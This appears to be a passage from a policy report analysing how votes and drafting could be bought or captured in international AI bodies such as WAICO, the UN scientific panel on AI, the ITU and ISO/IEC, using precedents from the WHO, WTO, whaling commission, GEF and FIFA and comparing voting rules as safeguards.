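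Suspicions of financial influence can easily go too far. Justin Curl, a law student, reports in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (*Lawfare*, 2024) that some observers thought the WHO was slow to declare COVID-19 an emergency for fear of losing China's voluntary contributions. But China gave little voluntarily at the time, and the WHO had a stronger reason for caution because it needed China's cooperation to learn about the outbreak.

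Curl estimates that an organization that only assessed the science of AI would cost between $5 million and $50 million a year. At the bottom of that range, a donor could supply half the budget for $2.5 million, far less than a campaign for votes in the General Assembly would cost. The donor could also pay only for reports on the risks it wanted studied, which would leave the organization knowing less about everything else without anyone having to alter a finding.

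### Companies that write the standards

Standards bodies rely on outside engineers to draft their texts. Only states vote at the ITU, but companies can join as non-voting members and send engineers to its study groups, where they submit proposals and negotiate a text. For most technical standards, the ITU then posts the text for four weeks and approves it if nobody raises a serious objection. A company's proposal can therefore become an international standard without any government casting a vote. Texts that affect regulation go through a slower procedure in which the ITU consults governments.

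At ISO and IEC, national standards bodies nominate the experts who write each draft, and the same bodies later vote on it. The experts are supposed to take part in a personal capacity, but companies pay the salaries and travel of many of them. A draft can also come from outside. Microsoft wrote the first version of Office Open XML, and a committee of companies at Ecma International, an industry standards group, expanded it before it went to ISO and IEC.

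Whoever writes the first draft of a standard chooses its definitions and can build in a method that the writer's company has patented or already sells. A country that sends no engineers sees the text late, when any change would reopen a compromise among its drafters. The country may still be bound by the result, because World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base their technical regulations on international standards.

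There are few good public counts of who writes standards documents, because the ITU, ISO and IEC do not usually publish their working documents. The best counts come from 3GPP, the industry group that wrote the 5G specifications the ITU later endorsed. By early 2020 Huawei had submitted more than 10,000 technical documents on 5G, more than any other company. Ericsson of Sweden came second, and Qualcomm, the leading American contributor, was well behind both.

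The number of documents a company submits is a poor measure of its influence, though. A company can split one idea into several proposals or resubmit a rejected one, and some Chinese local governments have paid companies for work on international standards, which rewards quantity. In 2016 the group had to choose a method for correcting transmission errors in 5G. Huawei backed one method and Qualcomm another, and the group adopted Qualcomm's for data and Huawei's for control signals. Two years later Chinese internet users accused Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, of having supported Qualcomm, the American company, and Lenovo's leaders publicly defended its patriotism. A company's engineers may therefore feel national pressure even in a group where states have no vote.

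Chinese companies have been especially active on surveillance standards at the ITU. The *Financial Times* reported in 2019 that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among those proposing standards for facial recognition and video monitoring, and that many developing countries adopt ITU standards as policy. American companies have tended to focus more on industry-led groups such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's basic protocols and gives governments no special role.

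That difference mattered in 2019, when Huawei and Chinese state-owned operators proposed that the ITU develop a replacement for those protocols, called New IP. American and European governments and many internet engineers objected, and the ITU did not take it up. Even if it had, most of the companies that run the internet could have kept using the existing protocols, which gave them an attractive outside option in Stone's terms. Huawei faced no comparable opposition on video surveillance, where fewer Western companies took part in the ITU's work.

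A secretariat's nationality can also be a poor guide to who leads the committee. The American standards institute runs the secretariat of the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, set up in 2017, but the subcommittee's first chairman, Wael William Diab, worked for the Chinese company Huawei.

### Expertise and money have to come from somewhere

Defenders of these arrangements can fairly argue that few others could do the work. The people who understand a new technology mostly work for the companies that build it, and an international secretariat could rarely match their pay. A small state might prefer a competent standard that Huawei or Microsoft drafted to no standard at all. If companies do the drafting, the state can also save its few experts for the subjects it cares about most.

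When the United States withdrew from the WHO, the organization lost US funding but did not become noticeably more independent. *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that the WHO expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by mid-2026. African governments asked donors for more flexible funding but did not suggest refusing earmarked funds. Some earmarked funding is probably additional, since a parliament may approve money for malaria that it would never give to a general budget.

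Members could make the WHO more independent by paying higher dues, but they have been reluctant. *The financial sustainability of the World Health Organization* describes how rich donor countries in particular resisted ending a long freeze on dues. Even after members agreed in 2022 to raise dues, they paid only about 70 percent of what they owed, leaving more than $184 million unpaid for 2025, according to Sassmannshausen. The WHO has also sought money from outside governments. *Who funds the WHO Foundation?* examines a charity, created in 2020, that raises money for the WHO from companies and wealthy individuals whose gifts the WHO faces restrictions on taking directly.

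The reply justifies accepting outside help, but not relying on a single source. In the 5G standards work, Huawei, Ericsson and Qualcomm each had engineers who could spot a rival's self-serving proposal, and the money to keep sending them to meetings. The WHO's malaria program had one main donor, and no other contributor had a comparable stake in limiting its influence.

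## How exposed today's international AI bodies are

Four international bodies that give each member one vote now work on AI, and each is open to different kinds of influence. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is new and has not yet held a vote. The UN General Assembly appoints a scientific panel on AI, and the ITU and the joint committee of ISO and IEC write technical standards for AI. There is no public evidence that anyone has bought a vote on AI in any of these bodies, so their rules are the main guide to how exposed they are.

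### A new organization in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Dominica, signed two weeks later, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). On November 9 the ministry put the number of founding members at 38, the state news agency Xinhua reported. The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. China ratified it first, by a decision of its legislature's standing committee on November 6.

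SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists WAICO's 37 members as of August 2026: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean and three in Europe. It repeats a Chinese estimate that they have nearly half of the world's population. The share is closer to 40 percent by the UN's figures, including 17 percent in China alone.

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO covers only civilian AI. Its functions include matching supply with demand among members, training people, and coordinating members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. A council of all the members makes decisions, and a secretariat carries them out.

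Under Article 7, the council needs a quorum of two thirds of all members and decides by consensus. If consensus fails "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes with two thirds of the members present and voting. Dominica, with about 66,000 people, has the same vote as China.

| Members | Quorum | Votes that carry a decision if only the quorum votes | Votes that carry a decision if every member votes |
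|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

With 38 members, a decision can therefore pass with 18 votes, fewer than half. (Magliveras gives 13 votes for a body of 29, but two thirds of 20 is 13.3, so it takes 14.) Abstentions lower the number further. If 26 members attend and eight abstain, 12 votes are enough.

The 18 least populous members on SESEC's list have about 165 million people in total, or 5 percent of the membership's population. They are unlikely to form a coalition, though, since countries such as Oman, Serbia and Zambia have little in common.

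Stopping a decision takes fewer members. Thirteen can defeat any proposal by voting no, or by staying away, since the remaining 25 do not make a quorum. Someone who wanted to block a WAICO standard could pay for 13 absences, which governments can easily explain by a late flight or a shortage of embassy staff.

WAICO's search for consensus gives less protection than it may appear to. In Dal Bó's model, a committee is safer from cheap capture if any member can insist on unanimity. WAICO's members must first seek consensus, which is close to unanimity, but two thirds of them can then decide without it. A government that objects knows the others can outvote it, so it can't ask for much in return for dropping the objection. A lot will depend on who decides that every effort to reach consensus has been exhausted. Magliveras expects the council to settle such matters in its rules of procedure, which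 it has yet to write.

### The first three members

WAICO will begin work with whichever three states ratify first, and its quorum will then be two. Magliveras warns that a single vote in favor could carry a decision, but that could happen only if the other member present abstains. Otherwise a decision needs two votes in favor, so two members can outvote the third.

This could matter because the council elects its chairperson, adopts the financial regulations and sets the scale of dues. A small group of early members could settle all of this, and later members would need two thirds of the votes to change it. A two-thirds rule tends to protect whatever members adopt first, as the whaling commission's three-quarters rule did.

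The International Organization for Mediation, a Hong Kong body whose creation China also led, is a recent precedent for starting small. It began operating in August 2025 after China, Nicaragua and Venezuela had ratified its convention, according to PISM, a Polish research institute. Nicaragua and Venezuela are also founding members of WAICO. Magliveras presumes that WAICO's organizers hope all the signatories will ratify at nearly the same time, which would remove the problem. There is also an innocent reason for a low threshold. Legislatures can take years to approve a treaty, so a higher number might have delayed WAICO's start.

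WAICO membership is open to all states, without criteria, but the council approves each application. The early members can therefore choose who joins later, so an outsider can't pack it with recruits as Japan packed the whaling commission. China invited the founding members to sign, and no council existed then to approve them.

### Who will pay for it

WAICO members will pay annual dues based on their contribution class at the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, possibly adjusted for their level of development. Under Article 9, WAICO may also take money from other governments, international organizations, companies and individuals, and it can earn revenue from joint projects. The council must approve any outside money, which may not distort WAICO's purposes or functions.

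Unlike the WHO, WAICO could take a gift directly from Huawei or Microsoft, with the approval of as few as 18 members. The rule against distortion is sensible, but the council that would enforce it also wants the money, and members that receive training or equipment from a donor have little reason to question the gift. Curl's lowest estimate for a body that assesses AI science was $5 million a year. If WAICO starts out that small, a large technology company could easily afford to become its largest funder.

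It is hard to say what capture would mean for WAICO, because a founder's interests and an organization's purpose can coincide. Magliveras calls it a project "devised and so far executed by one state", China, and its headquarters will be in Shanghai. But WAICO's agreement commits it to spreading AI technology to countries that lack it, and Chinese companies are keen to supply that technology. WAICO will be doing its job if it helps Kenya find the most suitable system, whoever makes it, but will have become something like a sales office if it only ever finds Chinese suppliers. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities and leaves open whether they will simply end up adopting Chinese-led standards. The platform's supplier recommendations may be better evidence of capture than any vote in the council.

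WAICO's defenders see equal votes as central to its purpose. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from a Tsinghua University research center, credits WAICO with giving developing countries a stronger voice. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". This is a fair argument, since the companies building the most capable models come from two countries. It would be more convincing if members other than China supplied a good part of the budget and staff.

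### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who write an annual report on existing research into AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments and other interested groups, first held in Geneva in July 2026.

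UN bodies including the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, screened candidates for the panel, according to Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. The Secretary-General then recommended a list of 40, and governments in the Assembly voted on it as a whole rather than on each candidate. The founding resolution allows at most two members of the same nationality, and the first panel has two Americans and two Chinese.

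That limit makes it hard for any one country to capture the panel by nationality alone, since a majority of 21 members must come from at least 11 countries. A sponsor could still seek out sympathetic experts of other nationalities, but they would have to pass the screening first.

The list came to the Assembly in February 2026. Such lists often pass without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded one. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The list passed by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

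The other 72 of the UN's 193 members cast no vote, which has several possible ordinary explanations. Small missions can't staff every meeting, some governments may have wanted to avoid offending Washington, and a member that owes two full years of dues loses its vote. Nobody has produced evidence that anyone paid for an absence, and doing so would not have changed the result. Even if all 72 had voted no, the list would have passed by 117 to 74. Among the members who did vote, 58 supporters would have had to switch sides to defeat it.

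So the vote was a poor target, except perhaps for a buyer who wanted to look less isolated. The screening was a better target because a few officials reduced the field to 40 names before the list reached the delegates. A government that objected to one name then had to accept or reject all 40.

Ukraine had this problem. It supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative said this person had close links to Russian institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank, which raised "serious concerns regarding a potential conflict of interest". Ukraine could only abstain and put its complaint on the record. Ukraine is at war with Russia, and the UN's account of the meeting includes no reply from Russia. But the concern applies widely, because although panel members serve in a personal capacity, many AI experts work for institutions that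 depend on a government or a company. Song Haitao, one of the two Chinese members, is dean of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute.

Once appointed, the panel members control the report. Britain's representative urged them to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. China's representative asked them to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries with little AI expertise, as a "core issue". Governments are free to make such requests openly, and China's reflects what many developing countries want. The WHO's experience with donors suggests the request would be more worrying if China also provided most of the panel's money.

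At the same meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo and St Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough of their arrears to keep their votes. There is no sign that anyone else put up the money. But the UN's rule resembles the one that let Lord Ashcroft restore Belize's vote on whaling, and a benefactor could learn from UN announcements which governments are behind on their payments.

A vote buyer has less to gain from the Dialogue. Magliveras points out that neither it nor the panel can produce binding rules. A government that wants to shape the Dialogue would do better to influence the agenda, the choice of speakers and the co-chairs' summary of the discussion. The co-chairs in early 2026 were El Salvador and Estonia.

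### AI standards at the ITU and ISO

Nearly every state already belongs to the ITU, so nobody can pack it with new governments. Its 194 members elect its leaders by secret ballot every four years, much as the FAO does, and a candidate's government could court votes in the same way. Most of the ITU's technical work on AI never reaches a vote. Companies can buy a place in the drafting quite cheaply, since joining one of the ITU's three sectors costs about 32,000 Swiss francs a year. When a facial recognition standard is obscure, a company's engineers may be the only participants who care about the outcome.

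The ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI has the more troubling precedent, because it belongs to the joint committee that voted on Microsoft's document format. Its standards have to pass the same two tests. In 2023 it produced ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organization should manage its AI systems. Auditors certify companies against this standard, so its wording affects businesses whose governments took no part in drafting it.

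A hypothetical ballot shows how the two tests work against different tactics. Suppose 40 participating members vote on a draft AI standard, 24 for and 16 against, and no observers vote. The draft fails both tests. It has 60 percent of the participating members' votes but needs two thirds, and 40 percent of all votes are against it when the limit is a quarter. Eight new participating members voting yes would bring support up to two thirds, but the 16 votes against would still exceed a quarter of all votes unless the total reached 64. The sponsor would therefore need 24 new yes votes, at least eight of them from participating members. It could also pass the draft by converting six opponents or persuading eight of them to abstain.

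Recruiting new member countries is therefore the expensive way to win such a ballot, which fits Microsoft's experience. A company that wants an AI standard approved would probably concentrate on national committees in countries that oppose it, where getting a few partners to join can turn a no into an abstention. Some countries let any company join their committee just before a vote, as Sweden did in 2007, and those committees are much more exposed than ones run by a ministry.

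### What could an AI power offer?

The whaling and Security Council cases involved ordinary aid, debt or loans. States that lead in AI control several things that other governments want and can't easily get elsewhere, some of which would work better than others for buying votes.

| Offer | Documented example | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses to buy advanced chips | American approval of sales to Emirati and Saudi companies, November 2025 | It can refuse the next license, but delivered chips stay |
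| Data centers | An American-backed campus planned for Abu Dhabi, announced in May 2025 | Hardly, once built, though it needs new chips every few years |
| Models that run on the developer's servers | Brief American export licensing of foreign access to Anthropic's models, 2026 | Yes, at once |
| Models that anyone can download | Chinese open models | No |
| Training places | 5,000 places for developing countries from China, July 2026 | It can cancel future courses |

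Chip export licenses are unusually well suited to buying votes. Unlike aid, a license costs the government that grants it nothing, and the recipient pays an American company for the chips. Governments rarely explain individual licensing decisions, so an outsider would struggle to connect one with a vote. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have sorted countries into three groups for chip exports. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before it took effect, and turned to deals with individual governments. These deals give Washington more freedom to reward and punish, whether or not it uses that freedom to buy votes.

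Access to hosted models and rented computing power would make a bargain even easier to enforce, because the supplier can cut it off the day after a vote. This resembles the IMF's practice of paying in installments. The threat of losing the service is also more serious than that of losing a grant if a country's hospitals or tax office have come to rely on it.

By contrast, an open model is nearly useless for buying votes, because governments that vote the other way can download it too. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* mentions public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced Chinese models, although the laboratories' leaders said the government had not pressed them to close their models. If China did restrict them, it could give access to friendly governments and withhold it from others.

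China's offers to developing countries are real, but they do not look like payments for votes. In CEIAS's collection of expert comments on WAICO's launch, *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová lists what Xi Jinping announced: training and seminars, cooperation centers with other regions and an AI system for weather warnings. She sees WAICO so far mainly as a container for China's existing work with individual countries. The 5,000 training places are for developing countries in general. If China divided them equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, each would get about 37. If it gave them all to WAICO's other 37 members, each would get about 135. The actual distribution would show whether members get special treatment, especially if researchers could compare it with who had places before July 2026.

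Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues that the application centers, open models, training and infrastructure that accompany WAICO could catch poor countries in a "tech trap", much as he thinks Chinese loans caught them in debt. Such dependence, though, can arise without anyone trading a vote. Ludovika, a Hungarian university publication, describes Serbia's membership as unsurprising because of the substantial Chinese investment in the country. But Serbia's ties with China long predate WAICO, so the investment may explain its friendliness without having been offered in exchange for its signature.

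American offers have so far come with different conditions. Washington agreed to the Abu Dhabi campus in return for Emirati investment in the United States and stricter controls to keep the chips from reaching others. In July 2026 it eased chip curbs for the UAE after Emirati support in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline listed with MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. That looks like a reward for political loyalty, but it has no known connection to a vote in an international body.

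SESEC's list of WAICO members includes Oman but neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia, the two Gulf states with the largest deals for American chips. Perhaps they stayed out to protect their supply. They may equally have seen little use in joining, as did most of the world's governments. Researchers could test this by following countries that apply for large chip licenses over the next few years and checking whether they join, leave or vote differently around the time of each licensing decision. As in Dippel's whaling study, they would need a comparison group, such as countries that buy the same chips under a standing exemption and don't need a favor.

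The method used in the Security Council research won't work for WAICO, because every member always sits on its council. Researchers may have to look instead at the weeks around contested decisions, which will be rare in a body that works mostly by consensus.

### Are these bodies too weak to capture?

Many people would reply that votes aren't worth buying in bodies that can't bind the United States or China. The United States voted against the UN panel's members and has not joined WAICO. Asia Society notes that WAICO has no major Western democracy among its founding members and runs parallel to the UN's work on AI. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, another of CEIAS's experts, calls China's bid for leadership of AI governance "more aspirational than impactful", though he warns against dismissing it. On this view, the most likely failure is that these organizations will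 meet and publish reports without changing what the governments and companies that build advanced AI do.

That seems right about WAICO and the Global Dialogue for the next few years. An organization with no binding rules, almost no budget and no secretary-general gives states little reason to buy votes. Japan's experience at the whaling commission also suggests this, since Japan could resume commercial whaling only by leaving. A state that leads in AI could leave an AI body and lose far less than Japan did, and Stone's theory predicts that such a state will accept equal votes only if it can ignore decisions that hurt it.

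But buyers seem to have paid for nonbinding votes in both the General Assembly and the whaling commission. A government might likewise pay for a resolution that declares its AI surveillance systems internationally accepted, or one that says most of the world rejects a rival's AI safety rules.

A body's weakness can also make its members' votes cheaper to buy. Governments that expect nothing to come of a vote have no reason to hold out for a high price, and journalists and legislatures back home are unlikely to be watching. The 72 members that cast no vote on the UN panel seem to have thought the matter unimportant, which may support the objection but would also make their votes cheap.

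The objection also depends on whom one expects these bodies to affect. They may never restrain the leading AI companies, but they could still shape what happens in countries that import AI, as ITU standards already do. If WAICO's members adopted a common standard for facial recognition in policing, it would apply to people in Cambodia and Tanzania even if the United States opposed it. Blablová thinks Chinese norms are more likely to spread through infrastructure and models than through documents. If so, China has less need to win votes at WAICO, and someone who tracked only the votes could miss most of its influence.

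WAICO could matter more for its effect on other institutions than in its own right. Blablová expects it to give China "a standing constituency for its UN positions". Basu's *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026) describes a wider shift in Beijing's diplomacy, from building infrastructure and promoting technical standards toward reshaping the norms and institutions that govern AI. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) connects this ambition to the growing quality of Chinese models. Magliveras asks how the UN, if it ever drafted binding rules, could leave out WAICO's work. WAICO's 38 members would be 59 votes short of a majority in the UN General Assembly, and many of them already vote with China there, so WAICO may add few new votes. It would still give its members a place to agree on a text before the rest of the Assembly saw it.

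The governments most worried about capture tend to stay away, which can make capture more likely. Any 13 WAICO members can block a decision, but few members have much reason to defy China. If 20 skeptical governments joined, they could defeat any proposal even if all 38 founding members voted for it. The founding members could refuse to admit them, but that would be awkward for an organization that advertises itself as open to every state. However, each new member makes WAICO look more legitimate, which is what Caster dislikes about Serbia's decision to sign. European governments would have to decide whether 20 votes in the council were worth making WAICO look more legitimate, which depends partly on whether they think it will ever decide anything important.

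## Voting rules and ballot secrecy as safeguards

WAICO's council has not yet written its rules of procedure, and the older bodies that work on AI can amend theirs. The voting rule affects how many votes a buyer needs, and the type of ballot affects whether the buyer can check that it got them, though no voting rule can stop a buyer from making an offer.

### Larger majorities

The table applies the rival-buyer model to a body with 38 members, WAICO's expected size. A buyer wants a decision to pass, and a rival will spend up to $10 million to defeat it. Every member votes and doesn't care which way it votes, so the buyer does best by paying all 38.

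| Votes required | Votes that pass a decision | Votes that block it | What the buyer must spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 20 | 19 | $20 million |
| Two thirds | 26 | 13 | $29 million |
| Three quarters | 29 | 10 | $38 million |
| Every member | 38 | 1 | $380 million |

Raising the threshold from a simple majority to three quarters almost doubles the price of buying a decision but nearly halves the number of votes needed to block one. If each vote cost $1 million and nobody bid against the blocker, blocking a decision would cost $19 million under a simple majority and $10 million under three quarters. Requiring a large majority therefore protects well against bad new rules but poorly against paralysis, and a company that profits from the absence of AI rules would have good reason to recommend it. At the whaling commission, the three-quarters rule kept Japan and its allies from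 lifting the ban, then helped them block a sanctuary.

Members could give each rule an expiry date to reduce the advantage of whichever rule they adopt first. If a standard lapsed after five years unless two thirds of members renewed it, its supporters would have to find 26 votes again. But someone who bought 13 votes could then also block the renewal of a good standard.

Requiring a larger majority does little against pivotal-vote offers. The buyer would make its offer to 27 members instead of 21 and would still expect to pay almost nothing.

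The safeguard also depends on whether the majority is of all members or only of those voting. If WAICO required two thirds of all members, and not just of those present and voting, an absence would have the same effect as a vote against, so a buyer would need yes votes and not just absences. This would make ordinary business harder, because many governments miss votes for innocent reasons. Under this rule, poor attendance would have defeated the General Assembly's appointment of its AI panel, since the 117 votes in favor were less than two thirds of all 193 members.

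### Consensus and the single objector

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has 166 members and treats a decision as agreed if no member present formally objects, so absence counts as consent. If four governments oppose a proposal, a buyer can get it adopted by persuading their four delegates to miss the meeting, without any of them having to vote for it. If even one attends and objects, the proposal fails.

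*In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* (Van den Bossche, 2025) recounts the best-known recent case of members blocking a WTO agreement. In February 2024, 126 members, 90 of them developing countries, asked the WTO to add an agreement on investment facilitation to its treaties. The agreement aims to simplify procedures for foreign investors and would have bound only the members that joined it. India refused because it objects to negotiations that the whole membership has not approved and wants the WTO to deal with older promises to developing countries first. South Africa and Türkiye later objected too. In February 2025 the three countries and a few others also blocked an agreement on electronic commerce that 66 members had requested.

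By March 2026 the investment agreement had 131 backers. South Africa and Türkiye had withdrawn their objections and only India was blocking it, according to *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation*, an opinion piece by Karl Sauvant and Rajesh Aggarwal in St. Martin News Network.

There is no sign that anyone paid India, which has long held its position publicly and was using its veto to bargain over other trade questions. But someone who wanted to hold up the same 131 governments would need to buy only one member's veto.

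The United States has used its veto even more persistently. For years it has stopped the WTO from filling seats on the Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes. In April 2025 Colombia, speaking for 130 members, proposed for the 86th time to start the appointments, and the United States blocked it again. The United States has also blocked a meeting's agenda to keep Venezuela from getting a panel on its complaint about American trade restrictions. Van den Bossche considers this an abuse of consensus. He is not a neutral observer, since he once chaired the Appellate Body, but the basic facts are not in dispute.

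India and the United States can withstand a lot of pressure. Small members have the same right to object, but Eldar doubts they could use it safely, and the WTO's record seems to fit that view. Small members may also win concessions by privately threatening to object, which the public record wouldn't show.

The African members and the African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) group nevertheless call consensus "non-negotiable" because, they argue, it protects the smallest and poorest members from the powerful. Van den Bossche agrees that governments are more likely to obey a decision they have accepted, and that an outvoted minority may simply ignore a rule that hurts it badly. This argument about compliance is also strong for an AI body, which could hardly force a state that builds frontier AI to comply.

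Nine WTO members, including Singapore, Switzerland and The Gambia, have proposed a commitment to "responsible consensus", under which governments would weigh the interests of the whole organization before objecting. Türkiye pointed out that nobody knew how this would work in practice. The United States liked the idea for procedural questions, but continued to block the start of Appellate Body appointments, which is a procedural step.

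Argentina has suggested a stricter rule, under which a member objecting to an agreement among a group of members would have to explain in writing which vital national interest was at stake and prove that it was. This would help against bought vetoes, because a government paid to object would have to give a public reason that other governments could examine.

Such a rule would be difficult to adopt. According to Naidu (2026), in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*, amendments to the consensus rule and to the separate rule on adding agreements among a group of members take effect only when every member accepts them. The treaty already allows a majority vote on most decisions when consensus fails, although members have almost never used it, but adding a group agreement requires consensus. In September 2026 India proposed conditions for such agreements. Trade β Blog's *India proposes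 guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) leaves open whether this meant that India's resistance was softening.

### Weighted votes and blocs

Weighted voting removes most of the reason to buy small states' votes. If votes at WAICO were proportional to dues, nobody would gain much by buying Dominica's. But if China paid just over half the dues, it could win every simple-majority decision on its own and block any decision that needed two thirds.

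A milder version is to give votes to groups of members. *FIFA's One Association-One Vote Rule* (2024) proposes replacing equal votes in FIFA's congress with block votes cast by the continental confederations, roughly on the model of the World Bank. It blames much of football's corruption on a democracy it considers deceptive, and argues that FIFA should be run for effectiveness, like the large business it has become.

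Block voting has some merit, because a $40,000 envelope for a single Caribbean official would no longer buy a whole vote in the congress. However, it could easily make bribery cheaper. If each confederation had as many votes as it has associations, and a majority of its associations decided how to cast them, Europe's 55 votes and Africa's 54 would together make a majority of 211. Just 28 European and 28 African associations could then carry a decision, or 56 in all, whereas equal votes require 106. If confederation leaders decided instead, a buyer would need to win over only a handful of people. Some of football's worst scandals involved people at that level, including Bin Hammam, who was head of Asian football when his Caribbean supporters received their envelopes.

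If FIFA weighted votes by money, Europe would probably dominate. Poor associations would lose their main way to get FIFA's leaders to share the World Cup's income.

Blocs also hide disagreement among their members. At the WTO in October 2026, the ACP group said nothing positive about agreements among only some WTO members, although two thirds of the group had joined the investment agreement (Trade β Blog, 2026). At FIFA, Japan would have had to vote with Asia for Infantino even while its own honorary president was running against him.

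### Requiring two majorities

The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, adopted a double majority in 1994. The World Bank had dominated the GEF's three-year pilot program, and developing countries wanted a more democratic system. The reform replaced voting based on shares in the World Bank, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–19 December 2025* (2025).

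Under the rules of procedure in GEF (2024), the 32-member council first seeks consensus. If it can't reach one, any council member can demand a formal vote on a matter of substance. The decision then needs support from 60 percent of all participating countries and from countries that have given 60 percent of all contributions. GEF had 177 participants in 2009, so a decision would have needed 107 of them. Any 71 countries could have blocked it, however poor they were, and so could donors that had given slightly more than 40 percent of the money.

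Both counts include countries that don't vote, so paying opponents to stay away achieves nothing. The vote is by roll call, so each country's vote is recorded. It can't take place until the meeting after the one where members receive the written motion, normally about six months later. A buyer can use that time to make offers, but rivals and journalists may notice them.

The fund that helps developing countries obey the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, uses a simpler version. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. Under Rule 17 of its procedure, as published by UNEP, the UN's environment program, the committee votes only after exhausting all efforts at consensus. A decision then needs two thirds of those present and voting, including a majority of each group. If all 14 vote, that means ten votes with at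 least four from each side, so four donors or four recipients can block a decision. According to UNEP's *Executive Committee*, the purpose is to keep either side from dominating.

Requiring the consent of both donor and recipient countries should make capture by vote buying harder. A government that had used aid to win the support of a hundred poor countries would still need the consent of the main donors, which are too rich to be swayed by such sums. The donors also couldn't push a decision through without the recipients. The drawback is that a buyer who wants to block a decision can target whichever group is cheaper to influence.

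It is hard to test whether the rules work this way in practice, because members have avoided voting. Jakobeit (2004) reports in *Enhancing the Voice of Developing Countries in the World Bank* that GEF's council had taken no formal vote by 2004 and that the ozone fund had also run on consensus. An evaluation by Pérez del Castillo (2009), in *Governance of the GEF*, again found that the council had never voted. Dippel compared votes with aid for whaling, but GEF's council had no votes to compare, so its record up to 2009 provides no evidence either way about vote buying.

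A voting rule can affect what members agree to even when they don't vote. Jakobeit argues that members estimate how a vote would go and settle on a consensus that reflects it, which gives recipients more influence in the discussion than they would have under World Bank rules. Marcoux, Peeters and Tierney (2011), in *Principles or Principals?*, looked for signs of this in how the GEF spent its money. They expected that after 1994 developing countries would get more of the aid they preferred, such as projects on local pollution, and that the World Bank, the donors' favorite agency, would lose much of its role. They found no dramatic change in either. Their paper is an early draft and covers spending, not votes, but it suggests that the new rule shifted less power than its supporters had hoped.

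One reason may be that donors set GEF's priorities outside the council, when they negotiate every four years how much money to give and what it should support. Pérez del Castillo interviewed almost the whole council and a sample of other members, and 74 percent of those interviewed thought these negotiations largely determined the council's priorities. Most members, including recipients, considered this inevitable.

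The effect of a double majority rule in an AI institution would depend on how the groups were defined. If one group consisted of the states whose companies build the most capable models, it might include only the United States and China. A majority of that group would require both votes, so each state would have a veto.

Using population as the second count could give one large member a veto. The Council of the European Union, one of Forethought's examples, passes most laws with the support of 55 percent of member states representing 65 percent of the population. China has more than two fifths of the population of WAICO's members, so the same population requirement would let it block any WAICO decision alone. The EU prevents this by requiring at least four states to block a law, and WAICO would need a similar condition.

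Developing countries may also dislike the higher thresholds that such systems tend to involve. Third World Network, an advocacy organization, reported that in 2019 the co-chairs of the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries, proposed a fallback vote that needed two thirds of the board and two thirds of each of its two groups, developed and developing countries. Each group had 12 board members, so five from either could have blocked a decision.

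### Secret and open ballots

In an open vote, a government's citizens can see how it voted, and so can anyone who paid or threatened it. The United States could punish Yemen in 1990 for voting against the Gulf War because the vote was public. A secret ballot hides the vote from outside powers like these, but also from the government's citizens.

FIFA uses both secret and open ballots. The corporate governance scholars Marco Becht and Luca Enriques explained the rules in July 2026 on the blog of the European Corporate Governance Institute. FIFA's congress elects its president by secret ballot, but its standing orders prohibit secret ballots for anything other than elections. A motion to dismiss the president counts as an ordinary vote, so it would be open, and any 15 associations could demand a roll call. One fifth of the associations, or 43, can require an extraordinary congress within three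 months, where a simple majority of the valid votes cast would be enough to remove him.

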